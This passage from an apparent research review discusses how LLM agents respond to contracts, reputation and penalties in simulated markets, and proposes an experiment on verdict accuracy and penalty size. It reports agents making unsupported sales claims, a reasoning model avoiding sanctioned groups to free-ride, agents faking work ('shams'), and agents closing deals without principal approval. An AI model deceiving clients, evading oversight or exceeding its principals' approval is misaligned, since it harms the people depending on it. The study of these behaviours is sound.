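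Contracts probably did worse in the barter market because they took more effort. In *CoopEval*, the players voted on one contract and then accepted or rejected it. In the barter market, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal, and they completed less than a quarter as many trades as they did with communication alone.

The reputation results weaken the case for a shared record. Models cooperated less often with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good reputation is worth less when less future trade is expected.

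Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens if users keep switching to whichever models earn the most. With no mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2%. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. Penalties can therefore work even if an agent never responds to them, because owners replace agents that keep losing money. Owners can choose dispositions as well as models, so verdicts may partly determine which dispositions stay in use.

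Real verdicts are less certain than those in these contracts. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yu (2026) studied AI merchants that face a penalty based only on noisy complaints. The penalty ignores the level of complaints that even honest sellers receive, and becomes stricter as a seller's reputation improves, because buyers check trusted sellers less. After losing reputation and sales, merchants removed claims they could not support. Yu found that telling agents to be truthful did not work reliably, which conflicts with the strong effect of instructions in the repair market. But the design also has merchants reflect on their losses, so the penalty may not work as well alone.

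### Agents that avoid verdicts or ignore them

Penalties have no effect on agents that can opt out of them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game without giving them a goal. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a shared fund. Members could pay to reward or punish one another in only one of the groups.

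Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose that group only 28% of the time and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Free-riding mostly coincided with avoiding sanctions, so the result does not show that reasoning models ignore sanctions they face. Other reasoning models behaved differently. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. If a market lets providers choose whether to be verified, as ERC-8004's validation registry does, the providers that need verification least may be the only ones that choose it.

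Clients also have to act on what they learn. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents order from restaurants and contractors for up to 100 customers. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A bad record does a provider little harm if clients buy before they compare. Fake credentials and reviews had little effect on the strongest models but drew payments from several weaker ones. The simulation had no memory of past purchases, so agents could not learn from bad ones.

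Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and money. Claude agents representing 69 employees agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking their principals to approve any of them. In parallel runs, a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People still rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Colleagues trading second-hand goods had little reason to cheat, so the project did not test verdicts. But it suggests that any system that relies on complaints will miss bad deals that principals don't notice.

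### An experiment on accuracy and penalty size

None of these studies varies the accuracy of a verdict and the size of a penalty separately. Ng and Shen also told their agents to be selfish, as did Tewolde and colleagues, but owners may not do this. The repair and barter markets each used a single model, although results can differ greatly between models. Under mediation in *CoopEval*, for example, GPT-4o achieved 24% of the possible gain and Gemini 3 Flash about 87%. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that a workable institution may perform poorly for a particular population of agents. The repair market also had a known last round, after which a provider had nothing left to lose. Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested.

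A better experiment would start with one provider agent and let a program play everyone else. The agent takes on the $10 sorting job, where a sham saves it $4, and the program checks every job, with d, f and L as in the honesty condition. The agent also receives a flat $10 for taking part, so that honest work is profitable in every version. Five versions would be enough to begin with:

| Version | d | f | L | Extra expected penalty for a sham | More profitable choice |
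|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $2 | $2.00 | Sham |
| B | 1 | 0 | $8 | $8.00 | Honest work |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | $8 | $3.20 | Sham |
| D | 0.7 | 0.3 | $20 | $8.00 | Honest work |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | $20 | $0.00 | Sham |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of a larger penalty, and comparing B with C shows the effect of a less accurate verdict. B and D make cheating equally costly on average, so an agent that weighs its expected losses should cheat equally often in both. If it cheats more in D, a larger bond can't fully make up for a poor verifier. In E the verdict is a coin toss, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to be honest. If E still produces fewer shams than the same job with no verdict, the agent is responding to the mention of a judge rather than the incentive.

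Detecting a fall in shams from 50% to 40% with 80% probability would take about 390 independent runs of each version. Researchers should repeat the experiment with several current models and compare agents that know d, f and L with agents that have to learn them from past verdicts. They could also add the four sets of instructions from the repair market. This would show how large a penalty, in dollars, has the same effect as one sentence about fairness.

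A second stage would let client agents decide whether to challenge the work. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) has a suitable rule, in which a seller backs its claim of high quality with $8 in escrow and a buyer can challenge the claim for $1. A seller that loses a challenge over a false claim forfeits the $8 and ends up $2 behind, so the lie must have gained it $6. The rule therefore deters lying only if buyers successfully challenge at least three-quarters of false claims. Researchers could vary the $1 fee to see whether the share of false claims successfully challenged reaches three-quarters, and whether sellers become more honest when it does.
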